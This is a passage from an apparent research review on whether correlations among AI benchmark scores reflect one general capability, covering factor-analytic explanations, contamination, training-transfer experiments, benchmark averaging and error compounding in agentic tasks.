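They also tested the method on ScienceQA and SEED-Bench with Qwen and Ministral models that they had not used to fit it. On questions the method classed as answerable from the text, these models were 11 to 40 points more accurate without the image than with only the image or only the options. On questions classed as needing both the text and the image, the models were 11 to 23 points more accurate with both than with the better of the two alone. These results support the classification for groups of questions, even though many individual labels are wrong.

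An easier version of the image-removal test would keep only the questions that need the image and recalculate the correlations between benchmarks. The human labels would be better for choosing these questions, because the automatic labels would probably mark many questions as needing the image when a model can answer them from the text.

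## Competing explanations of the general factor

A general factor summarises correlations between benchmarks without explaining them. Scores could correlate because one ability improves performance on every task, or because developers train many separate abilities at the same time. They could also correlate because the benchmarks draw on overlapping sets of abilities, share a test format, or have leaked into the training data. All of these causes can produce the same correlations, but they imply different forecasts. This section uses a running example of two benchmarks, A and B, that correlate at 0.7, and an untested task, C.

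### One ability or many trained together

Suppose benchmarks A and B depend on a single ability and each has a loading of 0.84 on it. The correlation between them is then the product of the loadings, about 0.7. If the ability rises by one standard deviation, scores on A and B both rise by 0.84 standard deviations, and the score on a third benchmark, C, rises by C's own loading. Epoch AI calls this the "deep" world. But a forecaster can't know C's loading before someone tests C. If it were 0.3, C would improve only about a third as fast as A.

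In the "contingent" world, the abilities behind A and B are unrelated, and the scores correlate because some developers put more money, data and compute into both. If a developer's total effort explains 70% of the variance in each score and the rest is independent, the correlation is again 0.7. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor here too, but it would be the developers' effort, and C would improve only if developers worked on it.

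Epoch AI counts the "Claudiness" component as "not very strong evidence" for the contingent world, because Anthropic's models turned out unexceptional at advanced mathematics without extra investment in it. A deep world in which developers can also add a few special skills would produce the same pattern.

Developers' spending might be better evidence. They invest heavily in specialised training data, such as simulated work environments for particular industries, and would have less reason to do so if a single general ability improved performance on every task. This evidence is still inconclusive, as Epoch AI points out, because training in those environments might also improve unrelated tasks.

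Epoch AI doubts that the number of tasks developers can add to training is limited in principle. But in the contingent world, a developer's mathematics scores would stall if it stopped working on mathematics, whereas in the deep world they would keep rising with its other scores.

### Overlap and mutual growth

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests can correlate without any general ability. In his sampling model, people have many small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a random selection of them. A score is the sum of the abilities the test uses.

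If test A uses a fraction a of the abilities and test B a fraction b, they have about a × b × N abilities in common. When every ability varies equally, that number is also the covariance of the two scores, and the variances are a × N and b × N. So

correlation = (a × b × N) / √(a × N × b × N) = √(ab).

Two tests that each use 70% of the abilities correlate at 0.7, and a test that uses 90% of them correlates at 0.67 with one that uses 50%.

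The formula has the same form as the one-factor model, with √a as the loading of test A. Thomson's model therefore produces exactly the same correlations as a single general ability, and factor analysis cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Two tests may share more abilities than they would if each drew them at random. If each test uses 10% of all abilities, random selection would give a correlation of 0.1, but the correlation would be 0.7 if 70% of those abilities were the same. Such a large overlap seems plausible for AI benchmarks, since most of them require a model to understand written English, follow instructions and keep track of intermediate results.

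If a developer improved all of A's abilities equally, B would improve 70% as much, because A uses 70% of the abilities that B needs. C would improve to the extent that it uses A's abilities. Any ability that C needs but no benchmark requires could still hold it back.

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2006, which psychologists call mutualism. Abilities start out independent but help one another grow. A simplified version with two abilities is

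A = own part of A + m × B

B = own part of B + m × A,

where m is the strength of the help. If the two "own parts" are uncorrelated and vary equally, solving the equations gives a correlation of 2m/(1 + m²). With m at 0.41, this is 0.7. Raising A's own part by 10 points raises A by 12 points and B by 5, even though no common ability exists. In AI models, this growth would have to happen during training or between generations. A model that learns to write better code might, for example, use it to check its mathematics.

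To distinguish a shared mechanism from a by-product of the particular models tested, Krakauer removed the general factor separately for models from two periods, eight from the first and seven from the second. He argued that if the same benchmarks still clustered together in both periods, the clusters would reflect how the models work.

After a general factor was subtracted from the scores on four benchmarks, the remaining correlations for four of the six pairs kept the same sign across the two periods, all negative. This is weak evidence, since the subtraction makes most of the remaining correlations negative in any period. With five benchmarks, the remaining correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond was -0.74 in one period and -0.77 in the other, much further below zero than subtraction alone would usually produce. But the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13.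 Krakauer concludes that a broad division between reasoning and carrying out procedures is part of the models' mechanism, while finer links depend on which models are in the data. With so few models, the broad division is uncertain too.

### Shared test methods

Test scores can also correlate because the tests use the same method, such as multiple choice. Psychologists check for this by examining convergent validity, which means that tests of the same trait agree, and discriminant validity, which means that tests of different traits agree less. In 1959, Campbell and Fiske introduced a design that examines both by measuring each of several traits with each of several methods. If multiple-choice tests of reasoning and knowledge agree more than a multiple-choice and a free-response test of reasoning do, sharing a method raises the correlation more than sharing a trait does.

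Two benchmarks with nearly the same purpose can still correlate imperfectly. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that models' estimated abilities on the easy and hard versions of ARC, a set of school science questions, correlate at 0.99. For the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME mathematics competition, the correlation is 0.80, about the same as Epoch AI's median correlation between different benchmarks in the same category.

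Desai and colleagues applied the two ideas to their 56 benchmarks, of which 17 test capabilities and 39 test safety. They sorted the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, then compared model rankings within and between concepts. The 53 models came from 31 families and included open models with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters.

They first removed eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. The other four ranked models differently from HELM, an earlier evaluation project, apparently because the scoring program didn't recognise the form in which models gave correct answers. The comparison with HELM was a crude check because it used only three models. Removing these benchmarks may also have made formatting look less important than it is.

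The close agreement between knowledge and reasoning rankings comes from the remaining 48. Summarisation was the only capability concept distinct from the others. The results held separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after it.

The researchers also tried to predict whether individual answers were correct. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared a statistical model that gives each AI model a single ability score for both benchmarks with one that gives it a separate score for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

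| Benchmarks paired | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Reasoning and reasoning | 0.016 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Allowing for separate abilities helped slightly more for a pair of reasoning benchmarks than for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, so the labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" don't mark distinct abilities in these data. The method can detect real distinctions, such as the one between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it answers harmless ones. Models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

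To measure the effect of the method, Desai and colleagues predicted the correlation between each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared an answer format. The formats were multiple choice, free response checked for an exact match, and free response graded by another language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they reduced the formats to two, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept disappeared.

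Bias tests showed a similar pattern. Scores for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark agreed more closely than scores for gender bias on two different benchmarks.

However, these results don't show that format produces the general factor. The main division was between benchmarks graded by a language model and the rest, while multiple-choice and exact-match benchmarks weren't clearly separate from each other. Format therefore can't easily explain why exact-match tests of different subjects correlate. Format and concept also overlap in the comparison, because a language model grades the free-response refusal tests.

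Desai and colleagues did not remove the general dimension before comparing concepts, so a strong general ability could hide a real difference between reasoning and knowledge. They suggest subtracting the first principal component in future work, although that has the side effect seen in Krakauer's results. Because all the benchmarks are single-turn, the study provides no evidence about agentic tests.

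*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) tested whether commonsense scores predict scores on other language tasks after controlling for model size, model family and scores on unrelated benchmarks. No correlation remained statistically significant. But there were few models for so many controls, and commonsense scores improved some predictions for model families left out of the fitting.

The choice of benchmarks might also raise the correlations. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that people design and use benchmarks that can separate the current leading models. If benchmark makers drop tests that rank those models in an unexpected order because the tests seem broken, scores on the remaining tests will correlate more strongly than the underlying abilities do.

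### Exposure to the tests

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contain benchmark questions. Developers search for exact copies, but a training example can pose the same problem in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call such examples semantic duplicates. They searched for these duplicates in about 260 gigabytes of training text from Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its data.

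Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming competition site CodeForces. The best standard filter removed at most 6.5% of the duplicates. Exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, were also in data that the Olmo developers had used for training, a problem they have since corrected.

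Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each benchmark and tested it on the other half. They also chose a related control benchmark for each one, to see whether the model had learned anything broader.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before (%) | After exact duplicates | After semantic duplicates | Control benchmark, before and after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
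| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.3 | 86.0 to 87.9 | TrueDetective: 28.3, then 28.3 to 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 43.4 | 28.4 to 36.8 | ARC-Challenge: 50.1, then 49.3 to 50.7 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 48.8 | 53.6 | HumanEval: 55.3, then 67.0 |

Olmo 3 improved by about 20 points on MuSR stories whose duplicates it had never seen, but it did not improve on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries. That suggests it learned how MuSR questions work rather than how to reason about mysteries in general. But Olmo 3 scores close to chance on TrueDetective, so this test might have missed a real improvement. The gain on MBPP did carry over to HumanEval, as one would expect if the model had practised programming.

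In a more realistic experiment, the researchers added four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions to a set of 10,000 training examples. For three different models, accuracy on the other 125 questions was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without duplicates. The researchers found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo's data, so they used the rate from MBPP, four per 10,000. Each question's share was small, but MuSR-like stories made up 5% of the training set, which is a lot for one benchmark.

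Contamination raises the correlation between two tests only if the same models benefit on both. Suppose scores on tests A and B are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, and contamination then adds 30 points on both tests for half the models. The correlation rises from 0 to 0.69. If the gains on A and B were independent, it would stay at 0. Models exposed to one benchmark are probably somewhat more likely to have been exposed to others, because newer models train on much more text and developers who prepare for one popular benchmark tend to prepare for others.

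A model can also have an advantage without having seen any of the questions, if its developer trained it on the same type of task. Researchers call this training on the test task. One remedy is to give every model the same preparation before testing it, as *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) did for GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of math word problems. The models' rankings on the two tests agreed much more after the preparation than before. Unequal familiarity had therefore been lowering the correlation for this pair, whereas it would have to raise correlations to create a general factor.

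### What training on one ability does to others

Researchers can test some of these explanations without training a model. They can put the same questions in two formats to measure how much the format affects scores, or write new questions after a model's release to reduce the chance that the model saw them in training. Epoch AI proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether it correlates with general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual. The choice of benchmark could also be biased, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract the most attention.

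A training experiment separates the explanations more directly.

| Cause of the correlation | Effect on B of training only on A | What happens to untested task C as scores on A and B rise |
|---|---|---|
| One shared ability | B rises | C rises according to its loading |
| Separate abilities trained together | None | C rises only if developers train it |
| Overlapping abilities | B rises by the part it shares with A | C rises by the part it shares with A and B |
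| Mutual growth | B rises if A helps it | C rises if A or B helps it |
| Shared method or exposure | B rises if it has the same format or leaked questions | None |

If training a model on benchmark A didn't improve its score on benchmark B, a general ability could still underlie both, because the training might have raised only skills specific to A. An improvement on B would also need checking, since the model may just have learned to answer in the required format.

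In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on 48,000 mathematics problems. In this method, a model tries to solve problems and receives a reward for correct answers.

| Benchmark | Subject | Qwen, before and after (%) | Gemma, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 14.3, 33.1 | 25.9, 28.4 |
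| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.4, 35.3 | 30.5, 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 42.4, 47.3 | 38.1, 35.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3, 66.1 | 69.3, 65.0 |
| ToolUse | Using tools | 30.9, 22.7 | 43.3, 52.6 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 66.2, 59.6 | 69.3, 68.1 |

Qwen improved on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and Gemma on four. Their scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14. Qwen's large gain in mathematics came with an eight-point loss in tool use, which should not have happened if training could only raise a single ability, as in the purest version of the deep world. But planning also improved by 12 points, which would not be expected if the abilities were wholly separate.

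Gemma is a weaker test because its mathematics scores hardly improved, so there was little improvement that could transfer to other tasks. Some of Qwen's gains may also come from learning the expected answer format. Its score on CoQA, a set of conversational reading questions, rose from 11.8% to 53.6%. The starting version of Qwen had not been trained to answer requests, and a score as low as 11.8% on reading questions suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected format.

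Cheng and colleagues attribute the mixture of gains and losses to the strategies a model uses. On 240 questions, the average number of different strategies across a model's repeated answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, although 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's samples. In their theory, training makes the strategies that work on mathematics more common everywhere. Performance on another task improves if those strategies also work there and declines if the task requires strategies that became rarer. This theory resembles Thomson's overlap, except that training on one task can also make a model worse at another.

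The type of training also matters. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 models and found that gains in mathematics carried over to other subjects after reinforcement learning but not after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions. Cheng and colleagues' results were more mixed. Their reinforcement learning also caused losses, and their fine-tuned Qwen model beat the reinforcement-trained one on GPQA Diamond. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics damaged other skills less than fine-tuning did, but brought only limited gains outside mathematics.

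*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using artificial logic problems and the same training budget. The fine-tuned model scored 97.3% on new problems of the same kind and the reinforcement-trained model scored 90.3%, but only the reinforcement-trained model improved on other reasoning benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to correctness didn't produce those improvements either. So a higher score on one test can come with less improvement on others, depending on how the developer achieved it.

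Few of these experiments train models to act as agents. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model learned to predict how a computer's command line would respond to an agent's actions. Its predictions improved by 14.2 points for the command line. They also improved by 11.5 points for software engineering, 11.8 for web search and 5.0 for another kind of tool use, although the model had not practised these three at that stage. This is substantial transfer between agentic settings, but the model was predicting how environments would respond, not completing tasks in them. The gains also appeared within the first ten training steps, so part of them may come from learning the form of the predictions.

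*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents and found that they transferred better to new settings when the training environment gave them more information to sort through and required more complex planning. Letting the agents reason step by step during training also helped preserve their performance in other settings.

Transfer from reasoning to agentic work looks less reliable. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to write mathematical proofs with the help of textbooks. The version that learned to consult the textbooks itself improved by 4.5 points on reasoning with specialist knowledge. But every trained version did worse than the original model at following prescribed procedures, possibly because training on proofs rewards valid arguments but not following each instruction exactly, which an agent on a long task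 also needs to do.

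## How well a few benchmarks represent general capability

Forecasters rarely have scores for the task they care about, so they use a few benchmarks as proxies for other tasks. How well this works depends on the number of models and benchmarks sampled. Testing more models gives a more precise estimate of the correlation between two benchmarks, but the number and variety of benchmarks determine which other tasks the result applies to.

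A study can include many models but few benchmarks, or the reverse. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of 0.96 between BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro across 188 models, enough to give a narrow 95% interval of 0.95 to 0.97. But the leaderboard they studied has only six benchmarks, none of them agentic, so no one could learn about agentic work by adding more models to it. Qian and colleagues had 15 benchmarks but only 11 models, and their intervals for how well a benchmark's ranking agrees with the others were typically 0.3 to 0.5 wide.

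Adding questions to existing benchmarks can't replace adding new benchmarks. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks, and derives an upper bound on the error from estimating generality with n tasks of m questions each. One part of the bound shrinks as m grows, but the other shrinks only as n grows. The paper later replaces both parts with a single term proportional to 1/√(nm), which would make questions and tasks interchangeable, but this term doesn't follow from the bound.

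### Averaging several benchmarks

Suppose k benchmarks all measure the general factor equally well, every pair correlates at r, and they share nothing else. Each benchmark then has a loading of √r. When we average the standardised scores, the general part keeps its variance of r, while the unique parts partly cancel out and their variance falls from 1 - r to (1 - r)/k. The average therefore correlates with the general factor at

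√(k × r / (1 + (k - 1) × r)).

For three benchmarks that correlate at 0.7, this is 0.94, so three benchmarks can measure the general factor well.

Predicting the score on a new benchmark is harder, because part of that score is unique to the benchmark. To get the correlation with the new score, we multiply the correlation with general capability by the new benchmark's loading (√0.7 ≈ 0.84), which gives 0.78. The table assumes that scores on the new benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points. The typical error is the standard deviation of the prediction errors.

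| Benchmarks averaged | Correlation with general factor | Correlation with new benchmark | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 8.6 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.84 | 8.2 |

A forecaster who had no benchmark results and always guessed the average score would have a typical error of 15 points. The first benchmark reduces that error by about 4 points, and all further benchmarks together reduce it by only 2.5 more.

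Some of the remaining error is noise in the new benchmark. If its reliability were 0.9, the average of three benchmarks would correlate at 0.82 with the new score once the noise was removed. The rest of the error comes from abilities that only the new benchmark requires.

An average correlates more strongly with its own components than with other similar benchmarks, which is one reason Epoch AI's index correlates so strongly with the benchmarks that go into it. In the example with three benchmarks, the average has a correlation of 0.89 with each component and 0.78 with a new benchmark.

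### When the new task is a different kind of task

The calculation assumes that the new task comes from the same pool as the existing benchmarks, so that it also correlates with each of them at 0.7. If it correlates with each of them at c instead, the average predicts it at

c / √((1 + (k - 1) × r) / k).

With three benchmarks and a c of 0.4, the benchmarks' average has a correlation of 0.45 with the new task. The typical error is 13.4 points, not much better than guessing the average score for every model. The correlations among the three benchmarks don't reveal c, so a forecaster who knew r almost exactly, from thousands of models, still wouldn't know how well the benchmarks' average predicts the new task.

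To predict performance on a new kind of task, using different kinds of benchmarks helps more than adding similar ones. For example, if benchmarks of the same kind correlate at 0.8 and benchmarks of different kinds at 0.5, the average of three benchmarks of one kind has a correlation of 0.54 with a task of an untested kind. Averaging thirty benchmarks of that one kind raises the correlation to only 0.56, while averaging three benchmarks of three different kinds raises it to 0.61.

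### How people choose benchmarks

Benchmarks are not a random sample of the tasks an AI model might do, partly because some tasks are cheaper to run and easier to score than others. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* notes that standardised tests are relatively cheap to run, and that many widely used ones are fixed sets of multiple-choice questions. *AI Cartography* describes the six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard as widely used tasks with relatively objective metrics. A project that takes several weeks is expensive to run and hard to score, so benchmark collections contain few tasks like it.

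Benchmark makers also look for tasks that current models do poorly on. BIG-Bench Hard, for example, consists of 23 of the most difficult tasks from a larger collection. Scores on such tasks start low and have more room to rise, so they may improve faster than scores on a typical task.

Choosing tasks by difficulty can also make the general factor look more important. *AI Cartography* separated each benchmark's scores into a general part and a part specific to that benchmark. For BIG-Bench Hard, the specific part had no reliable relationship with model size or with any type of later training. The specific parts of IFEval and MATH, which have more clearly defined tasks, did vary with the type of training. A mixture of unrelated hard tasks may not test any specific ability that developers can improve, so only the general factor would explain its scores.

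The number of models tested on a benchmark affects whether researchers can analyse it. The Artificial Analysis data in Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* include GPQA Diamond scores for 513 of 548 model configurations, but only 117 have scores on GDPval, which compares models' work on paid professional tasks. Zhu dropped APEX-Agents, an agentic benchmark, because it had only 26 scores, below the minimum of 60. Zhu also left the only multimodal benchmark, MMMU-Pro, out of the main analysis, because requiring a score on it would have cut the table from 96 configurations to at most 66.

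These decisions were sensible, and Zhu made them without looking at the scores. But they favour popular benchmarks, which developers have the most reason to train for, so the correlations may overstate how well these benchmarks predict performance on tasks that nobody has prepared for. Not all agentic tests are rare, though, as τ²-Bench, a test of tool use, had 428 scores.

### Counting effective dimensions

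Sha and Zhao's effective dimensionality measures how much separate information a set of benchmarks contains. It uses the eigenvalues λ from principal component analysis:

effective dimensionality = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²).

For k standardised benchmarks that all correlate at r, the effective dimensionality simplifies to k / (1 + (k - 1) × r²). The six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard have an effective dimensionality of 1.7 across 4,576 models, the same as six benchmarks that all correlate at about 0.7.

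We can't tell from effective dimensionality how many abilities a set of benchmarks measures. In the earlier example, six reasoning and six agentic benchmarks correlate at 0.8 within each group and 0.7 between the groups. They measure two distinct abilities, and their effective dimensionality is 1.68. Twelve benchmarks of a single ability that all correlate at 0.75 have almost the same value, 1.67.

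Sha and Zhao also measured effective dimensionality across individual questions within benchmarks, where noise inflates it. BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, has an effective dimensionality of 29 across 153 models. Only eight of its components were larger than those from shuffled data, and only the first two were reasonably consistent when the researchers split the models into random halves. With ten models, the effective dimensionality falls to 7. Sha and Zhao therefore treat it as an upper limit that depends on which models are in the data.

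Their results suggest that subject labels are a poor guide to a benchmark's variety. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, from biology to economics, but model rankings on different subjects correlate at 0.95 on average, and its effective dimensionality is 1.1. A benchmark of function calling, in which a model chooses and fills in software commands, has 20 categories but an effective dimensionality of 1.5. Within BigCodeBench, 100 tasks that use the same software library have an effective dimensionality of about 18, compared with 19 for 100 tasks spread over seven libraries. A forecaster may therefore learn very little from adding a benchmark on a new subject.

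### How much the choice of benchmarks affects a ranking

Sha and Zhao tested every way of keeping four of the leaderboard's six benchmarks. The best combination put 97% of model pairs in the same order as the full set did, and the worst put 88% in the same order. Both figures are inflated because the four benchmarks also count towards the full ranking.

First place is much less stable. The model that leads when the six benchmarks have equal weights lost first place in 38% of the 10,000 trials in which the researchers weighted them randomly. That model ranks only 441st on MATH.

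They also prove that if two benchmarks correlate at ρ, no weighted average of them can correlate with both at more than √((1 + ρ) / 2). The equal-weight average reaches this limit. Giving one benchmark more weight raises the average's correlation with that benchmark but lowers its correlation with the other. The limit is 0.92 when ρ is 0.7, and 0.60 for GPQA and IFEval, which correlate at -0.27 in the selected set of 188 models.

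The theorem applies only to benchmarks included in the average. If two components each correlate with their average at 0.92, a new benchmark that correlates with both components at 0.7 would correlate with the average at only 0.76.

*AI Cartography* compared the leaderboard's overall ranking with a ranking by the estimated general factor, after controlling for who submitted each model and how they trained it. The two rankings correlated at 0.86, lower than the roughly 0.97 that the simple model's formula for averages would give for six benchmarks that correlate with one another at 0.7.

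Only one of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1% was still there after the adjustment. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.86 would have kept more than a third of them there, so the adjustment must have affected the leading models especially strongly. Some of their lead may still have been real ability, because the adjustment removes differences between contributors, and *AI Cartography* acknowledges that these partly reflect better training data and more compute.

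### Predicting one benchmark from the others

Zhu tested directly how well an average represents a benchmark outside it. Zhu used the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks to predict each of the four economic benchmarks from the other eleven. Zhu split the configurations into five groups and tested the predictions on each group after fitting them on the other four.

Zhu mainly compared the average of the eleven other scores with three factors extracted from those scores. Both were fitted with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients.

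| Predictor | Variance explained in economic benchmarks | Typical error (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the other benchmarks | 77% | 0.474 |
| Three factors | 81% | 0.433 |

For eleven benchmarks that correlate at 0.79, the average in Zhu's data, the formula for a single general factor also gives 77%. The match is partly luck, since the 0.79 is based on ranks and the individual correlations vary. But it suggests that the economic benchmarks behave much like the rest of the collection.

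Using three factors reduced the average squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. On a benchmark with a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error would fall from 7.1 to 6.5 points. The reduction was nearly the same (0.038) with one row per base model. It was slightly larger on the eight other benchmarks, averaging 0.048, so what the additional factors capture isn't specific to economic tasks.

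The result depends on the prediction method. Zhu also tried random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees. Three factors did worse than the average with both methods, by 0.23 with random forests and 0.18 with gradient boosting. Tree methods usually need more data than 96 rows, and here they were less accurate than ridge regression even when they used only the average. The ridge regression result is therefore more credible, but the reversal shows how little data there is for choosing between one dimension and several.

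Parallel analysis nevertheless found only one factor because, as in Krakauer's data, a strong first factor left little variance for a second to explain. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a total of 12. To count as a factor, the next had to exceed 1.57, nearly two-thirds of what was left, but it was 0.91. A dimension too small to pass this test can still slightly improve predictions on most benchmarks. Zhu concludes that researchers should run both kinds of test and state which one supports their claim.

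Zhu got the 77% and 81% by leaving out only one economic benchmark at a time, so the predictors of GDPval, for instance, included the other three. The predictors of Terminal-Bench v2.1 also included an even more similar benchmark, Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding. The results therefore don't show how well academic tests alone would predict economic ones. Zhu acknowledges that leaving out all four economic benchmarks at once would be a stricter test. Kearns's prediction test has a similar limitation, because the subtasks he left out came from the same benchmark as the predictors.

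Release date and measures of model scale alone explained 46% of the variance. Much of the success in predicting economic scores may therefore come from distinguishing older, smaller models from newer, larger ones.

Individual models can also be far from their predicted scores. Three factors explained 88% of the variance in GDPval scores, but Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations above its predicted score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was among the models that did worse than predicted. Zhu suggests that GDPval rewards agentic behaviour that the other benchmarks measure only indirectly.

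### Comparing benchmarks with outside measures

Zhu's test can't show whether benchmark scores predict independently assessed professional work. That would require a measure of performance from outside the original collection of benchmarks.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* tested how well commonsense scores predict performance on eight other language tasks, using 23 openly available models from six families. The four original commonsense tests had an average correlation of about 0.92 with one another. If the eight tasks came from the same pool as these tests, the average of the four scores would correlate with each of them at about 0.95. But commonsense scores consistently improved predictions only for False Beliefs, which concerns what characters wrongly believe, and TRIP, which concerns whether events are physically plausible.

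The study's controls made this a demanding standard, and some tasks were very short; one had only 31 questions. Still, close agreement among the commonsense tests didn't guarantee that they would help predict other tasks. Revised versions of the tests, which correlated with one another at only about 0.75, didn't predict the tasks substantially better or worse.

A change in testing conditions can alter a ranking. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) ranked the same systems on nine benchmarks in two ways, through the programming interface that developers use and through the chatbots that the public uses. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.52. It was 0.96 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but only 0.11 for MMLU and 0.07 for GSM8K. Recent models score close to the maximum on these two older tests, so ceiling effects may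 account for much of the disagreement.

*Hatevolution* (2025) ranked 20 models on fixed hate-speech benchmarks and on time-sensitive tests, and found negligible or negative correlations between the rankings. These results make a strong positive correlation unlikely, but 20 models are too few to establish that models with better scores on the fixed benchmarks do worse on the time-sensitive tests. The study also covers only one narrow task, so it is better evidence about fixed hate-speech tests than about general capability.

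Dhar and colleagues claim more broadly that scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, correspond poorly to people's preferences between models and to performance on practical tasks. They support this with charts of different models' scores but don't report correlation coefficients, so it is hard to judge how weak the relationship is.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) evaluates how ten models affect the people who use them. For positive effects, the median rank correlation across 26 benchmarks was 0.73, the same as Epoch AI's median for capability benchmarks. But the correlations ranged from -0.57 to 0.98, and the lowest was for a benchmark on financial topics. With ten models, a benchmark unrelated to the others would have a correlation of -0.57 or lower about one time in 20. This result is weak evidence that the financial benchmark ranks models in the opposite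 order to the others, but it is much too low to be explained by chance if the true correlation were 0.73.

*CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict events in simulated worlds, compared its scores with three sets of real-world forecasting results. The correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, but each comparison had only four to six models. Even with six models, a correlation of 0.79 is compatible with a true value of zero. Combining the comparisons gave a correlation of 0.73, which would be unlikely if the true correlation were zero (p = 0.009).

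The paper argues that its score captures something about forecasting beyond general capability, because the three separate correlations exceed the score's correlation of 0.76 with Artificial Analysis's general index. The combined figure doesn't exceed it, and the panels are too small to settle the question. More relevantly, the parts of the score about models' beliefs were almost uncorrelated with the general index. If that holds for more models, the index wouldn't help predict performance on those parts, however precisely it measured general capability.

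## Whether reasoning and vision scores predict agentic scores

The steps of an agentic task depend on one another, whereas a question in GPQA Diamond needs only a single answer. To fix a bug in SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model has to find the relevant code, change it so that the project's tests pass, and notice and undo its own mistakes along the way. Its score also depends on the harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools.

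Developers would like to predict agentic scores from such questions because the questions are much cheaper to run. At the prices given in *PACE*, testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified costs about $600, while 100 short questions can cost about $1. But *PACE* classifies all four of its agentic benchmarks as requiring recovery from errors, and only two of its 19 non-agentic benchmarks as testing it.

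### How errors build up over many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Then

chance of success = pⁿ.

On a 100-step task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds 37% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds 90% of the time. A gap of 0.9 points on a short test therefore becomes a gap of more than 50 points on a long task. The first model has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, and the second has the same chance at 693 steps, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

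Under this arithmetic, the model with the higher accuracy per step does better at every task length, so a perfectly precise short test would rank models exactly as a long task does. Real tests are less precise. On a test of 500 questions, the gap between 99% and 99.5% accuracy is smaller than its standard error, but on a 100-step task the same accuracies per step give success rates of 37% and 61%. Long tasks can therefore show differences that are too small to measure on a nearly saturated short test.

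A model that scores lower on a short test can do much better on long tasks if it recovers from more of its errors. If a model has accuracy p per step and recovers from a share c of its errors, its chance of a lasting error at each step is (1 - p) × (1 - c), ignoring the extra steps that recovery takes. A model with 99% accuracy that recovers from half its errors completes 61% of 100-step tasks, while a model with 98% accuracy that recovers from 95% of its errors completes 90%.

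Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose a model makes no errors on half its tasks and is right 98% of the time at each step on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if its errors were spread evenly. Clustering can also make recovery harder. A model that misunderstands how a program works may make several mistakes as a result and recognise none of them. So researchers can't calculate success on long tasks from single-step accuracy alone and have to compare the two kinds of score directly.

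### Three results that seem to conflict

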